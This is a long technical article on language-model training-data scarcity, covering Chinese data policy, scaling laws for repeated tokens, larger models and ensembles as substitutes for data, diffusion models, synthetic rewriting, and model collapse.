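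The shortage of Chinese text doesn't stop Chinese companies from training large models. Qwen3's training set is about nine times the size of the estimated public stock of Chinese text, so most of it must have come from other languages, private sources or machine-written text. The shortage is more likely to affect what models know about subjects that people mainly discuss in Chinese. In tests that Beijing researchers published in 2023, an early version of ChatGPT described the basketball player Yao Ming, a man, as the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States. It also confused two classic Chinese novels.

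The Chinese government now treats data as strategic infrastructure. In June 2026, its National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, energy, healthcare and finance. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) connects the plan to a wider strategy to bring AI into Chinese industry. Global Times' *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* gives an official total of 1,565 petabytes by the end of June, up more than 60% in three months.

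At 6 bytes per token, 1,565 petabytes of text would be almost 900 times Epoch's estimate for the whole world, so most of the data can't be the kind of text used in pretraining. These datasets may give Chinese developers an advantage in factories or hospitals without adding much to the supply of ordinary Chinese prose.

The Chinese government is also building collections of text. Chen reports in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race* (2026) that analysts see language data as a "more winnable" contest for China than advanced chips, although they still worry about scarcity and quality. According to Stan, Chinese publishers have begun adding bans on AI training to their works, which could shrink the supply further.

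## What repeated data and extra compute can replace

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens of public human text assumes that a model can usefully train on the same page three to five times. If a model learned as much from every later pass as from the first, developers would never run out of text. Developers could also use extra compute to train a larger model, or several models, that would learn more from each page.

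### The value of a repeated token

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how quickly repeated text loses its value. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, and some made up to 1,500 passes over their data. To describe the results, the researchers put a smaller quantity, effective data or D′, in place of D in the Chinchilla formula. It is the number of fresh tokens that would have lowered the loss by as much:

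D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. With that value, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before it.

Four epochs consist of a first pass and three repeats. The repeats are worth 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) = 2.72 times the dataset's size in fresh text, so all four passes together are worth 3.72 times its size. For 16 epochs, the 15 repeats are worth 15 × (1 − e^(−15/15)) = 9.48 times its size, which brings the total to 10.48 with the first pass.

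| Epochs | Worth in fresh data | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 × U | 97% |
| 4 | 3.72 × U | 91% |
| 8 | 6.59 × U | 80% |
| 16 | 10.48 × U | 63% |
| 64 | 15.78 × U | 23% |
| No limit | 16 × U | falls to zero |

In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained on 178 billion unique tokens.

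A compute-optimal developer needs about ten times as much data for each new generation. By this formula, a developer with no new text could get the equivalent by training on its existing text for just under 15 epochs, which would use about 47% more compute than training on fresh text. The generation after that would need a hundred times the original data, but repetition can't make the original data worth more than 16 times as much.

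### When repetition makes a model worse

In the formula, an extra pass over the data never raises the loss, though it may not lower it. Real models can overfit by memorising repeated text, which does raise the loss. This happened to some of Muennighoff and colleagues' models, including ones trained for 44 epochs. The researchers left overfitting out of the formula because they expected that suitable regularization, meaning any technique that discourages memorising, could prevent it.

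Lovelace and colleagues put it back in. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. First they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs that made a single pass. Then they used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were fresh, and treated the gap between the prediction and the actual loss as the cost of repetition. The simplest version of their law adds one term for that cost:

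L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

Repeated tokens count in full towards D, but each repeat also adds a penalty, which is larger for big models and small datasets. The coefficient that scales this penalty, P, was about 0.023 with ordinary training settings. If a model processes 20 tokens per parameter over four epochs, it sees 5 unique tokens per parameter, and the penalty is 0.023 × 3/5, or 0.014. If it processes the same total over 16 epochs, it sees only 1.25 unique tokens per parameter, and the penalty is 0.023 × 15/1.25, or 0.28, which is 20 times as large.

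This one-constant version explained 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated data, compared with 58% for effective data. A version with four constants did better still, and in it each further epoch adds a larger penalty than the last.

Lovelace and colleagues then tested each law by training the model it predicted would be best for a fixed amount of text and compute. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so the table lists its natural logarithm, which is the loss.

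| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Law | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 3.23 |
| | | Muennighoff and colleagues | 500 million | 7 | 3.17 |
| | | Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 3.13 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 2.94 |
| | | Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million | 6 | 2.93 |
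| | | Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 2.92 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| | | Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| | | Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The larger models trained for fewer epochs did better in every comparison, and they also did best on average across 19 language tests. With 500 million tokens, a developer who doubled the compute budget and followed either of the older laws would have ended up with a worse model than before.

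Stronger weight decay can prevent much of this damage. Weight decay is a form of regularization that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each adjustment, so the model keeps only the patterns that the data repeatedly reinforces. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0, P fell by about 70%, to 0.007. Strong weight decay makes a model slightly worse if its training data isn't repeated, so it helps only when text is scarce relative to compute. With 250 million unique tokens, the law predicted that it would start to help at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. With three times that much compute, the best recommended model had a loss of 3.01 with strong weight decay and 3.14 with the standard setting.

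### Measuring a repeat directly

Both laws give the value of a repeated token through a formula fitted to many runs at once. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) instead compared repeated text directly with fresh text. For each model size, they trained a series of models on different amounts of fresh text and plotted the loss against the amount. They then trained a model of the same size on repeated text and used the curve to find how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. In one case, two passes over 25 billion tokens gave the same loss as 46.2 billion fresh tokens, so the 25 billion repeated tokens were worth 21.2 billion fresh ones, or 85% as much.

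The main experiment covered five model sizes from 23 million to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 tokens processed per parameter, and 1 to 16 epochs. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Values above 1 are probably noise, because the loss curve is so flat that a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in tokens. In the 25-billion-token example, an error of 0.002 in the loss would move the 85% estimate to anywhere between 63% and 112%.

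How quickly repeated data lost value depended on the number of tokens per parameter. At 300 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were still worth about 65% as much as fresh ones on average after eight epochs. At 5 tokens per parameter, their value was zero or negative. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and 21 of them ended up worse. An effective-data formula can't represent this because it never gives repeated tokens a negative value.

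They found that the cost of repetition, compared with the same amount of fresh text, depended almost entirely on one number:

z = (R − 1) × N/U

The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, the same ratio as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. The parameter count N here includes the embeddings. Repetition raised the loss by about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where 0.01 bits per byte is roughly 0.03 in the per-token loss used so far. Four epochs at 20 total tokens per parameter give a z of about 0.6 and raise the loss by about 0.01 bits per byte, which is why four epochs appeared to add almost no loss in 2023.

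Chai and Xiong also calculated a critical epoch count, at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average:

R ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

At 20 tokens per parameter, 20^0.24 is 2.05, so the critical count is about 5.5 epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, it is about 10.6. The formula fits well at 300, where the measured values ranged from 10.0 to 11.8, but it is slightly too high at low ratios, since the measured values up to 20 tokens per parameter were between 4.0 and 5.3.

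The count rises with overtraining because an overtrained model has more unique text per parameter. A model trained for ten epochs on a total of 300 tokens per parameter still gets 30 unique tokens per parameter, more than a compute-optimal model gets in a single pass.

### More epochs or larger models

Researchers disagree about how to use extra compute when there is no more text. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and, beyond a certain budget, fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong find that epochs and parameters should grow at about the same rate, roughly in proportion to the square root of compute, until the loss stops improving near the critical epoch count.

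Chai and Xiong argue that many apparent conflicts in this field come from holding different things fixed. Whether larger models tolerate less repetition is a good example:

| Held fixed as models grow | Result |
|---|---|
| Unique tokens, at 1 billion | The best number of epochs falls from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion |
| Unique tokens per parameter, at 2.5 | The best number of epochs on web pages stays between 3.7 and 4.4 |
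| Tokens processed per parameter, at 20, with half of them from text seen eight times | The cost of repetition on web pages falls by a third between 45 million and 1.2 billion parameters |

A larger model trained on the same text has less unique text per parameter, so z rises and the model overfits sooner. If the text grows with the model, z hardly changes. A researcher could therefore correctly report that a larger model size makes repetition more harmful, makes no difference, or makes it slightly less harmful, depending on how much the text grows with the model.

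This explanation doesn't settle the dispute over epochs and parameters, because all three groups gave their advice for a fixed number of unique tokens. Lovelace and colleagues instead trace their disagreement with Muennighoff and colleagues to the Chinchilla constants. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken these from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and the constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass models. Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants, which raised the figure to 99%. With the new constants, the same effective-data law favors larger models and fewer epochs.

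That explanation of the formula is convincing, but Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice. With 25 billion unique tokens, their recommended model had 27% fewer parameters than the one calculated from the Chinchilla law and reached a lower loss with the same compute. Refitting the constants doesn't account for this result. However, it is only one comparison, and loss changes little with model size near the best split. In Chai and Xiong's fits, ignoring the penalty from repetition when choosing the split raised the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte.

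Lovelace and colleagues still disagree with Chai and Xiong, largely because they considered different ranges of models. Chai and Xiong predicted that with 500 million unique tokens, loss would stop improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Lovelace and colleagues continued to reduce loss on that amount of text with a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three epochs. But their model processed only 0.7 tokens per parameter, while Chai and Xiong's main experiment never went below 5. Chai and Xiong accept that larger models might bring further gains outside the range they tested.

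One conflict is harder to explain. Chai and Xiong found that repeated data keeps more of its value when a model processes more tokens per parameter, while *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports the opposite, based on values inferred from a fitted law. Chai and Xiong show that this method greatly magnifies small errors. They also used no weight decay, whereas the other team tuned it for each run, so the training recipe may be part of the reason for the conflict.

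### From small models to frontier ones

These experiments are all very small by current standards. The largest model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained had 8.7 billion parameters, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model is almost 50 times bigger. Lovelace and colleagues used at most 6 billion unique tokens, while Meta trained that Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens.

It is unclear how to extrapolate over such a distance. In Lovelace and colleagues' simplest law, the penalty depends only on ratios, so it stays the same when the model and the text grow in proportion, while the gain from extra passes shrinks. Combining their penalty with the refitted Chinchilla constants gives a rough estimate. For a model with 2 trillion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, going from one pass to four would lower the data term by 0.015 but add a penalty of 0.014, leaving almost no net gain. For a model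 like Llama 3, which has far more text per parameter, the gain would be 0.012 and the penalty only 0.002.

The four-constant version of the law is more pessimistic. At standard weight decay, the penalty it predicts grows with roughly the square root of scale, even if model size and the amount of text grow in proportion, but with strong weight decay the penalty doesn't grow. These exponents are too uncertain to rely on at a thousand times the tested scale, but they suggest that regularization could determine whether large models can safely train on repeated data.

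Chai and Xiong's critical epoch count may also be lower for large models, even though it barely changed with size in their runs. Embeddings made up 53% of their smallest model and only 15% of their largest. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, this shrinking share nearly halved the harm from repetition between the two models, and the benefit of fresh data happened to fall by about as much. Embeddings are already a negligible share of a frontier model, so the harm from repetition would stop falling while the benefit of fresh data kept shrinking. The critical count should then gradually fall as models grow.

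Most recent open models are also sparse, while Chai and Xiong tested dense ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives a critical count of 5.7 epochs using all parameters and 11.4 using only the active ones. Their experiments don't show which figure to use.

### Repeating one scarce source

Developers rarely need to repeat all their data, because some kinds of text run short much earlier than others. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematical text, medical data and languages other than English as scarce. A developer can mix a scarce source into a large supply of fresh web pages and repeat only that source.

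Repeating only part of the data does less harm than repeating the whole dataset, according to Chai and Xiong. They trained small models on mixtures of fresh text and a subset from the same source that the model saw several times. Every mixture did worse than entirely fresh text, but the increase in loss was only about a quarter of what their law for full repetition implied. In a run with 20 tokens per parameter, drawing half of the text from a subset seen twice raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte. With a subset seen eight times, the increase was between 0.02 and 0.035.

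Their results on web pages suggest a rule of thumb for how many times a developer can repeat a source before the loss penalty reaches 0.01 bits per byte. The limit rises as the source's share of the training run falls, from about 5 passes when it makes up half of the run to about 20 when it makes up a tenth.

Other details matter even when the totals are the same:

- Repeats should be far apart. When a model read each portion of the data several times in a row instead of once per epoch, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte.
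- It is better to repeat a lot of text a few times than a little text many times, although the difference was only 0.004 in the case that Chai and Xiong tested.
- Code wears out faster than prose. After 16 epochs, a model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its best result, while one trained on books had not got worse at all. The more predictable the text, the sooner the model overfits.
- Splitting the same text into different tokens on each pass helps under heavy repetition. Over 16 epochs it lowered the loss by 0.15, but over four epochs or fewer it did slight harm. Having a model rewrite the text is a more ambitious version of the same idea.

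These experiments compare repeated text with fresh text of the same kind, but a developer who is short of mathematical text doesn't have more of it and would realistically have to add ordinary web pages instead. If a model learns little mathematics from those pages, repeating the mathematical text 20 times could still be the better choice, even though it worked less well than fresh text in the experiments.

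Developers can also make up for a shortage of one kind of text by adding another. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of their English training text with Python code and found that this could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests that involved only English.

### What an infinitely large model would save

A developer can also compensate for missing text by making the model larger than is compute-optimal, but the three-term loss formula implies a limit on how much text this can save.

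At the compute-optimal split, α times the size term equals β times the data term. The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two add up to:

(1 + β/α) × B/D^β

An infinitely large model has no size term. If it trains on a smaller dataset, D∞, the loss above the irreducible level is just B/D∞^β. It matches the compute-optimal model when the two expressions are equal, which gives:

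D/D∞ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

An infinitely large model would need roughly a seventh to a ninth of the data that a compute-optimal model needs for the same loss. The compute-optimal model needs 2.05^(1/0.366), or 7.1, times as much data with the refitted Chinchilla constants, and 8.5 times as much with the original constants. Lovelace and colleagues' fits to other data and training settings give ratios between about 6 and 8.

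That is less than the tenfold growth in data that one generation requires. The saving is also available only once, because the ratio doesn't depend on how much data the developer starts with. A developer who already had an infinitely large model would need the usual multiples of data to improve further.

Most of the data saving comes from the first increases in compute, and further savings take far more compute. The table uses the refitted constants and compares each model with a compute-optimal model that has the same loss.

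| Parameters | Data needed | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.2 times less | 1.4× |
| 10× | 3.5 times less | 2.9× |
| 100× | 5.3 times less | 19× |
| 1,000× | 6.3 times less | 160× |
| Infinite | 7.1 times less | Infinite |

Making a model three times larger more than halves the training data it needs, with only 40% more compute. The larger model would cost more to run, whereas developers who overtrain have been choosing models that are cheaper to run.

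The formula assumes a single pass over the text. The penalty for repeating data grows with model size, so a developer can't combine this sevenfold saving in full with the 16-fold gain from repetition. The combined saving is therefore less than the product of the two, which would be more than a hundredfold.

The formula may also be wrong for models this large. It implies that doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model, because its data term ignores model size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of model on four amounts of unique text, from 100 million to 400 million tokens, and tuned the number of epochs and the weight decay for each. Extra text helped the large models more. A formula that links size and data predicted the loss of the models trained on the most text with an average error of 0.006, compared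 with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form.

Their formula is also an unreliable guide to the infinite-model limit. It puts the irreducible loss at 0.306, far below the 1.8 or so in the Chinchilla fits. Tokenizers and data differ, but the gap probably means that a fourfold range of data is too narrow to estimate the irreducible loss. The figure of 7 to 9 is best read as a consequence of the standard formula, not a measured limit.

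### Savings from regularization and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured how far compute can replace data when compute is unlimited. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest achievable loss.

Making the model larger and repeating the text soon stopped helping. With standard weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each. Larger models needed up to about 30 times the usual weight decay. With it, loss fell steadily as model size increased, and extrapolating the trend gave a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

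Kim and colleagues then did better than an infinitely large model by averaging the predictions of several 300-million-parameter models, each trained on the same text with a different random starting point and data order. Three such models were enough to beat 3.43. With an unlimited number of them, the trend pointed to 3.34, or 3.27 if each one overfit a little more. Averaging probably helps because text often contains several clues to the next word. A single model tends to learn one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones.

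Kim and colleagues estimated that combining more and larger models could match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. This saving and the factor of 7 to 9 from the loss formula are measured from different baselines. The formula compares an infinitely large model with a compute-optimal one that reads its text once. Kim and colleagues compare their method with a recipe that already uses oversized models and repeated text, and they allow both unlimited compute. Their saving comes on top of whatever oversized models and repeated text achieve, so the total saving compared with a compute-optimal model should be larger than fivefold.

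At the growth rates used in the previous section, a fivefold saving would postpone a shortage of text by 15 months to two years. Kim and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that the saving would persist with more data, but their main experiments used a dataset almost 80,000 times smaller than Llama 3's.

The larger obstacle is compute. A compute-optimal model for 200 million tokens has about 10 million parameters. Training eight models of 300 million parameters for 16 epochs each on the same tokens takes about 3,800 times as many operations as training that one model. With the same multiple, the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training set would require about 1.5 × 10³⁰ operations, about 3,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Developers could adopt the parts that need the least compute, such as stronger weight decay and two or three models instead of one, long before they had enough compute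 for the rest.

Kim and colleagues trained a single model of 300 million parameters to imitate a group of eight models. The single model kept 83% of the group's improvement and takes less compute to run than the group. Surprisingly, a model also improved when it learned from another model of the same size.

Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematical text. A group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than the default method did with all 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But the default method used settings from earlier work and made only one pass through the text, so part of the gain may come from better tuning. The abstract of the 2026 published version omits the 17.5-fold figure but keeps the 9% average improvement on general tests.

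### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from those before it. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random anywhere in a passage. Different tokens are hidden on each pass over the same text, so the model has new predictions to make and might learn more from repeats than an autoregressive model would.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used Muennighoff and colleagues' effective-data formula to compare how much each type of model gets out of repeated text, and reported an advantage for diffusion. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage and then removed most of it. They trained both types with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens:

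| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With standard weight decay, diffusion models performed much better than autoregressive models. With strong weight decay, both types improved and their performance was close, and the same happened at two other sizes. Xu and colleagues conclude that the earlier comparisons mostly showed that the autoregressive models had too little regularization.

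The final figures show that the original gap of 0.28 can't be treated as the benefit of diffusion itself, but they don't show that autoregressive models are better. Researchers can calculate an autoregressive model's loss exactly, but they can calculate only an upper bound for a diffusion model, so its true loss may be lower than 3.48. Xu and colleagues had also tuned the strong weight decay for autoregressive models and reused it unchanged for diffusion.

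Hiding tokens may still help a little. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on both the normal text and a copy with random tokens hidden, while keeping the strong weight decay. The loss fell at every model size, by 0.006 for the smallest model and about 0.03 for the two largest. They estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, which would postpone a shortage by two to four months. The largest gain on a standard test was ten percentage points, from 45% to 55%, but that test uses yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 50%.

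## Text written by models as training data

A model learns less each time it trains on the same page, partly because the words never change. Developers can have a language model reword the page before each repeat. Language models can also write new text, with no obvious limit on how much. Whether this synthetic data relieves the shortage depends on how much a model can learn from it that it wouldn't have learned from the human text alone.

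### Where new information comes from

In rewriting, also called rephrasing, a developer gives a model an existing document and an instruction, such as to turn the document into an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. The developer then trains on the result, usually alongside the original. For example, in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used a model to turn a sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method into a question about where the method came from, followed by the answer. The facts still come from the source document, but the model being trained has different text to predict.

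To generate text from prompts, researchers give a model little more than a topic. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, picked keywords at random from web pages and had a model with 7 billion parameters write textbook chapters about them. A keyword contains almost no information, so the facts in the chapters come from what the model learned in its own training.

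Either method becomes distillation when the model that writes the text is stronger than the model that trains on it. The stronger model has usually trained on far more text, and its output contains some of that knowledge. Distillation is very useful for a developer who is behind, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to distill from. Experiments that use a strong model to rewrite text can therefore overstate how much synthetic text would help the most advanced models.

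A filter or checker can add information too. If a model writes ten answers to a maths problem and a program keeps only the correct ones, the remaining answers are more reliable than the model's usual output. No such program exists for ordinary prose, so developers usually have another model judge it.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) discusses a common objection to rewriting, which is based on the data processing inequality. By this theorem, processing data can't add information about its source, so if a model has learned only from a certain set of documents, its rewrites can't contain more facts about the world than the documents did. The theorem is correct, but rewrites could still help because models don't learn everything that their training text could teach them. This is also why a second pass over the same text helps.

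### Learning from a stronger model

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on as many as 200 billion tokens of web text, synthetic text or a mixture. With large data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text, and training only on textbook chapters was notably worse. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

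In Kang and colleagues' fits, the best mixture also has a lower irreducible loss than web text alone. If so, rephrasing not only speeds up training but also lets models reach a loss that no amount of web text alone would. But the web text in this comparison was unfiltered, and Kang and colleagues liken rephrasing to aggressive filtering, so a developer who already filters carefully should gain less.

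The model that does the rewriting doesn't have to be very strong. Rewrites by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters were more useful than those by a 3-billion-parameter version, but a 70-billion-parameter version did no better, and its encyclopedia-style rewrites were worse.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts the compute used to produce the text, which earlier scaling studies had left out. Reading a token and writing its replacement takes about 4 operations per parameter of the rewriter, and training on the new token takes 6 per parameter of the new model. If the two models are the same size, producing and training on a rewritten token takes about 67% more compute than training on a natural one.

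Roberts and colleagues found that the best share of rewrites in the training data rose with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². In their main experiment, the rewrites came from FinePhrase, a collection of 486 billion tokens, and the rewriter was a small model with 1.7 billion parameters that had trained on 11 trillion tokens. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes how FinePhrase's creators compared prompts, rewriters and source texts before producing it.

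At the larger budget, they trained a 22-billion-parameter model with and without rewrites. The rewrites lowered its average loss over 16 collections of text from 1.061 to 0.983 bits per byte. A third of that improvement came from a single collection of computer code, which the rewriter's training data had covered better than the natural text did. On eight of the 16, including Wikipedia and several sets of general web pages, the loss changed by 0.016 or less. Much of the gain therefore looks like distillation. Still, the rewriter's ability did not limit the new model, which had a lower loss than the rewriter on ten of the 16 collections with about a tenth of the training compute.

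Distillation is more obvious in mathematics. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) selected maths documents from the web and had open models combine ideas from several documents into new questions, then write the answers. They continued training Llama models on this text. With 4.5 billion tokens of it, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 60.0% of problems on a standard maths test and an 8-billion-parameter model solved 71.3%, as the fitted curves had predicted.

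Qin and colleagues conclude that the gains start to level off at around 300 billion tokens, but that is 67 times as much text as they trained on. The same curves predict that the smaller model will be ahead of the larger one at a trillion tokens, by 83.1% to 82.6%, which is implausible enough to cast doubt on the forecast. The experiment shows steady gains up to 4.5 billion tokens but provides little evidence of where they stop.

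### Rewriting a fixed stock of text

Developers already use synthetic text to cope with limited data, and Kim and colleagues name Kimi K2 as one example. To measure how much synthetic text helps when the amount of human text is fixed, they reused the set-up from their study of unlimited compute, with 200 million tokens and a 300-million-parameter model. Careful repetition and strong weight decay gave a loss of 3.55. Having an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite every document up to 32 times lowered the loss to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text. The 32 rewrites together were about 18 times as long as the originals, and the gain was levelling off by that point.

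Kim and colleagues got more out of the same approach by making longer documents:

- Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, raised the gain from 1.48 to 1.64 times.
- Splitting the original into pieces and inserting explanations that lead from one piece to the next raised it to 1.80 times.

The gains from both methods showed less sign of levelling off than those from simple rewriting, apparently because models could train about five times longer before they overfit. These gains also add to those from averaging the predictions of several models.

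Some of the benefit from the rewrites could be distillation, because the rewriter was much stronger than the model being trained. But when Kim and colleagues made the trained model five times larger, the rewrites helped it more. If the benefit came only from the rewriter's greater knowledge, a stronger model should have gained less.

Roberts and colleagues started with 5 billion tokens of text. For each of four model sizes from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size on only that text, apart from 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions. At every size, training on a mixture of original and rewritten text beat the best run on the original text alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes over the original text to 71% with enough for 24. Rewriting can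 therefore help even when almost no knowledge comes from outside the original text.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* is more pessimistic about large models. It estimates a ceiling on how much fresh text any number of repeats or rewrites can be worth:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

D is the number of unique tokens, R* is the ceiling as a multiple of D, and K, ρ and σ are constants fitted separately for repetition and for rewriting. Both exponents are negative, so the ceiling falls as models grow and as they get more text per parameter, and it falls much faster for rewriting than for repetition. The table uses the fitted constants to calculate the total worth of a dataset, including the original text, at 20 unique tokens per parameter.

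| Parameters | With unlimited repeats | With unlimited rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 15 × D | 36 × D |
| 600 million | 5 × D | 1.7 × D |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 2.5 × D | 1.03 × D |

If the last row is right, rewriting is useless for any model of current size, but the largest model used to fit the formula had 600 million parameters. Roberts and colleagues dispute the extrapolation because rewrites helped their 22-billion-parameter model. But that model had as much natural text as it needed, and its rewriter had been trained on more code, so it isn't a fair test of a fixed stock of text. Their 3-billion-parameter model is a better test, but it had fewer than 2 unique tokens per parameter. At that ratio, even the formula predicts that rewrites can add almost four times the original text. Neither study tested a large model with plenty of text per parameter and a rewriter no stronger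 than itself, which is the case that matters most to a frontier developer.

Yu and Xiong report the largest gains. They used reinforcement learning to train a rewriter with 1 billion parameters, rewarding it for good writing, faithfulness to the source and text that the model being trained had not yet learned. Whenever that model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and generated a new batch of text. With a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of human text, the method was worth 5.2 times as much as repeating the human text for a model with 400 million parameters, 3.7 times for 1.1 billion and 3.4 times for 2 billion.

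These multiples are based on average accuracy in nine tests, not on loss, and many of the rewrites were in question-and-answer form. On average, the largest model did better than one trained on the same number of fresh tokens. But on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the best continuation of a passage, it closed only 42% of the gap between training on repeated text and training on fresh text. Some of the advantage probably comes from practice with the format of the tests.

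The smallest model made up 79% of the gap between repeated and fresh text with the rewards, but only 39% without them. Only 35% of the untrained rewriter's question-and-answer texts were faithful to their sources, compared with 96% of the trained rewriter's. Some outside knowledge entered at this stage, because Yu and Xiong trained the faithfulness checker on 10,000 judgements from one of Google's Gemini models.

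### Why rare cases vanish

An unfaithful rewrite does limited damage if a model trains on it once, but the damage can build up if that model then writes the training data for the next one. Shumailov and colleagues called this process "model collapse". In the simplest version, a developer trains a model on human text, has it write a new dataset, trains a second model only on that dataset, and so on. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when no human text remains in the training data.

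Rare cases disappear first. Suppose a fact appears in only one of a dataset's million documents. Even a model that learns every frequency perfectly will mention the fact, on average, in one document per million it writes. The chance that a new set of a million documents omits it is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If the fact is missing, no later model trained on those documents can recover it.

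| Documents with the fact at the start | Chance of loss after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost none | almost none | almost none |

Real models probably lose rare cases faster, because their output tends to be more typical than human text. Yu and Xiong found that the untrained rewriter's versions were more predictable than the originals and lacked their long tail of unusual writing. *Position* (2026) warns that the losses would most affect small languages, dialects and marginalised viewpoints, which are already rare in training data.

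Losing rare cases can also change the scaling law. One of the theories described earlier holds that more data helps mainly by supplying rarer patterns. If that is right, and synthetic text has no patterns beyond a certain rarity, then past some point adding more of it won't lower the loss. *A Tale of Tails*, by Dohmatob and colleagues, studies collapse in these terms.

### Whether keeping the human text prevents collapse

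Developers normally keep their human text. In response to the early work on collapse, Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each new batch of synthetic text to it. In the example above, a fact from one human document could then become rarer but never disappear. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a similar set-up, in which the share of real data falls from 100% to 15% over six stages.

A simple calculation shows why keeping earlier data limits the buildup of error. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, and an estimate from one batch of real data has a variance of 1. If every model trains only on a batch written by the previous one, each round adds another 1 to the variance. If the developer keeps all the earlier batches, the newest one makes up only 1/k of the data in round k, so it adds 1/k². The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, stays below 1.65.

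| Round | Synthetic data replaces the old data | Synthetic data adds to the old data | Fresh real data every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data only) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), researchers have shown that adding data in this way keeps the error from growing without limit in linear regression, a simple statistical model. However, the table also shows that the error never falls below what the real data alone would give, while fresh data would keep reducing it.

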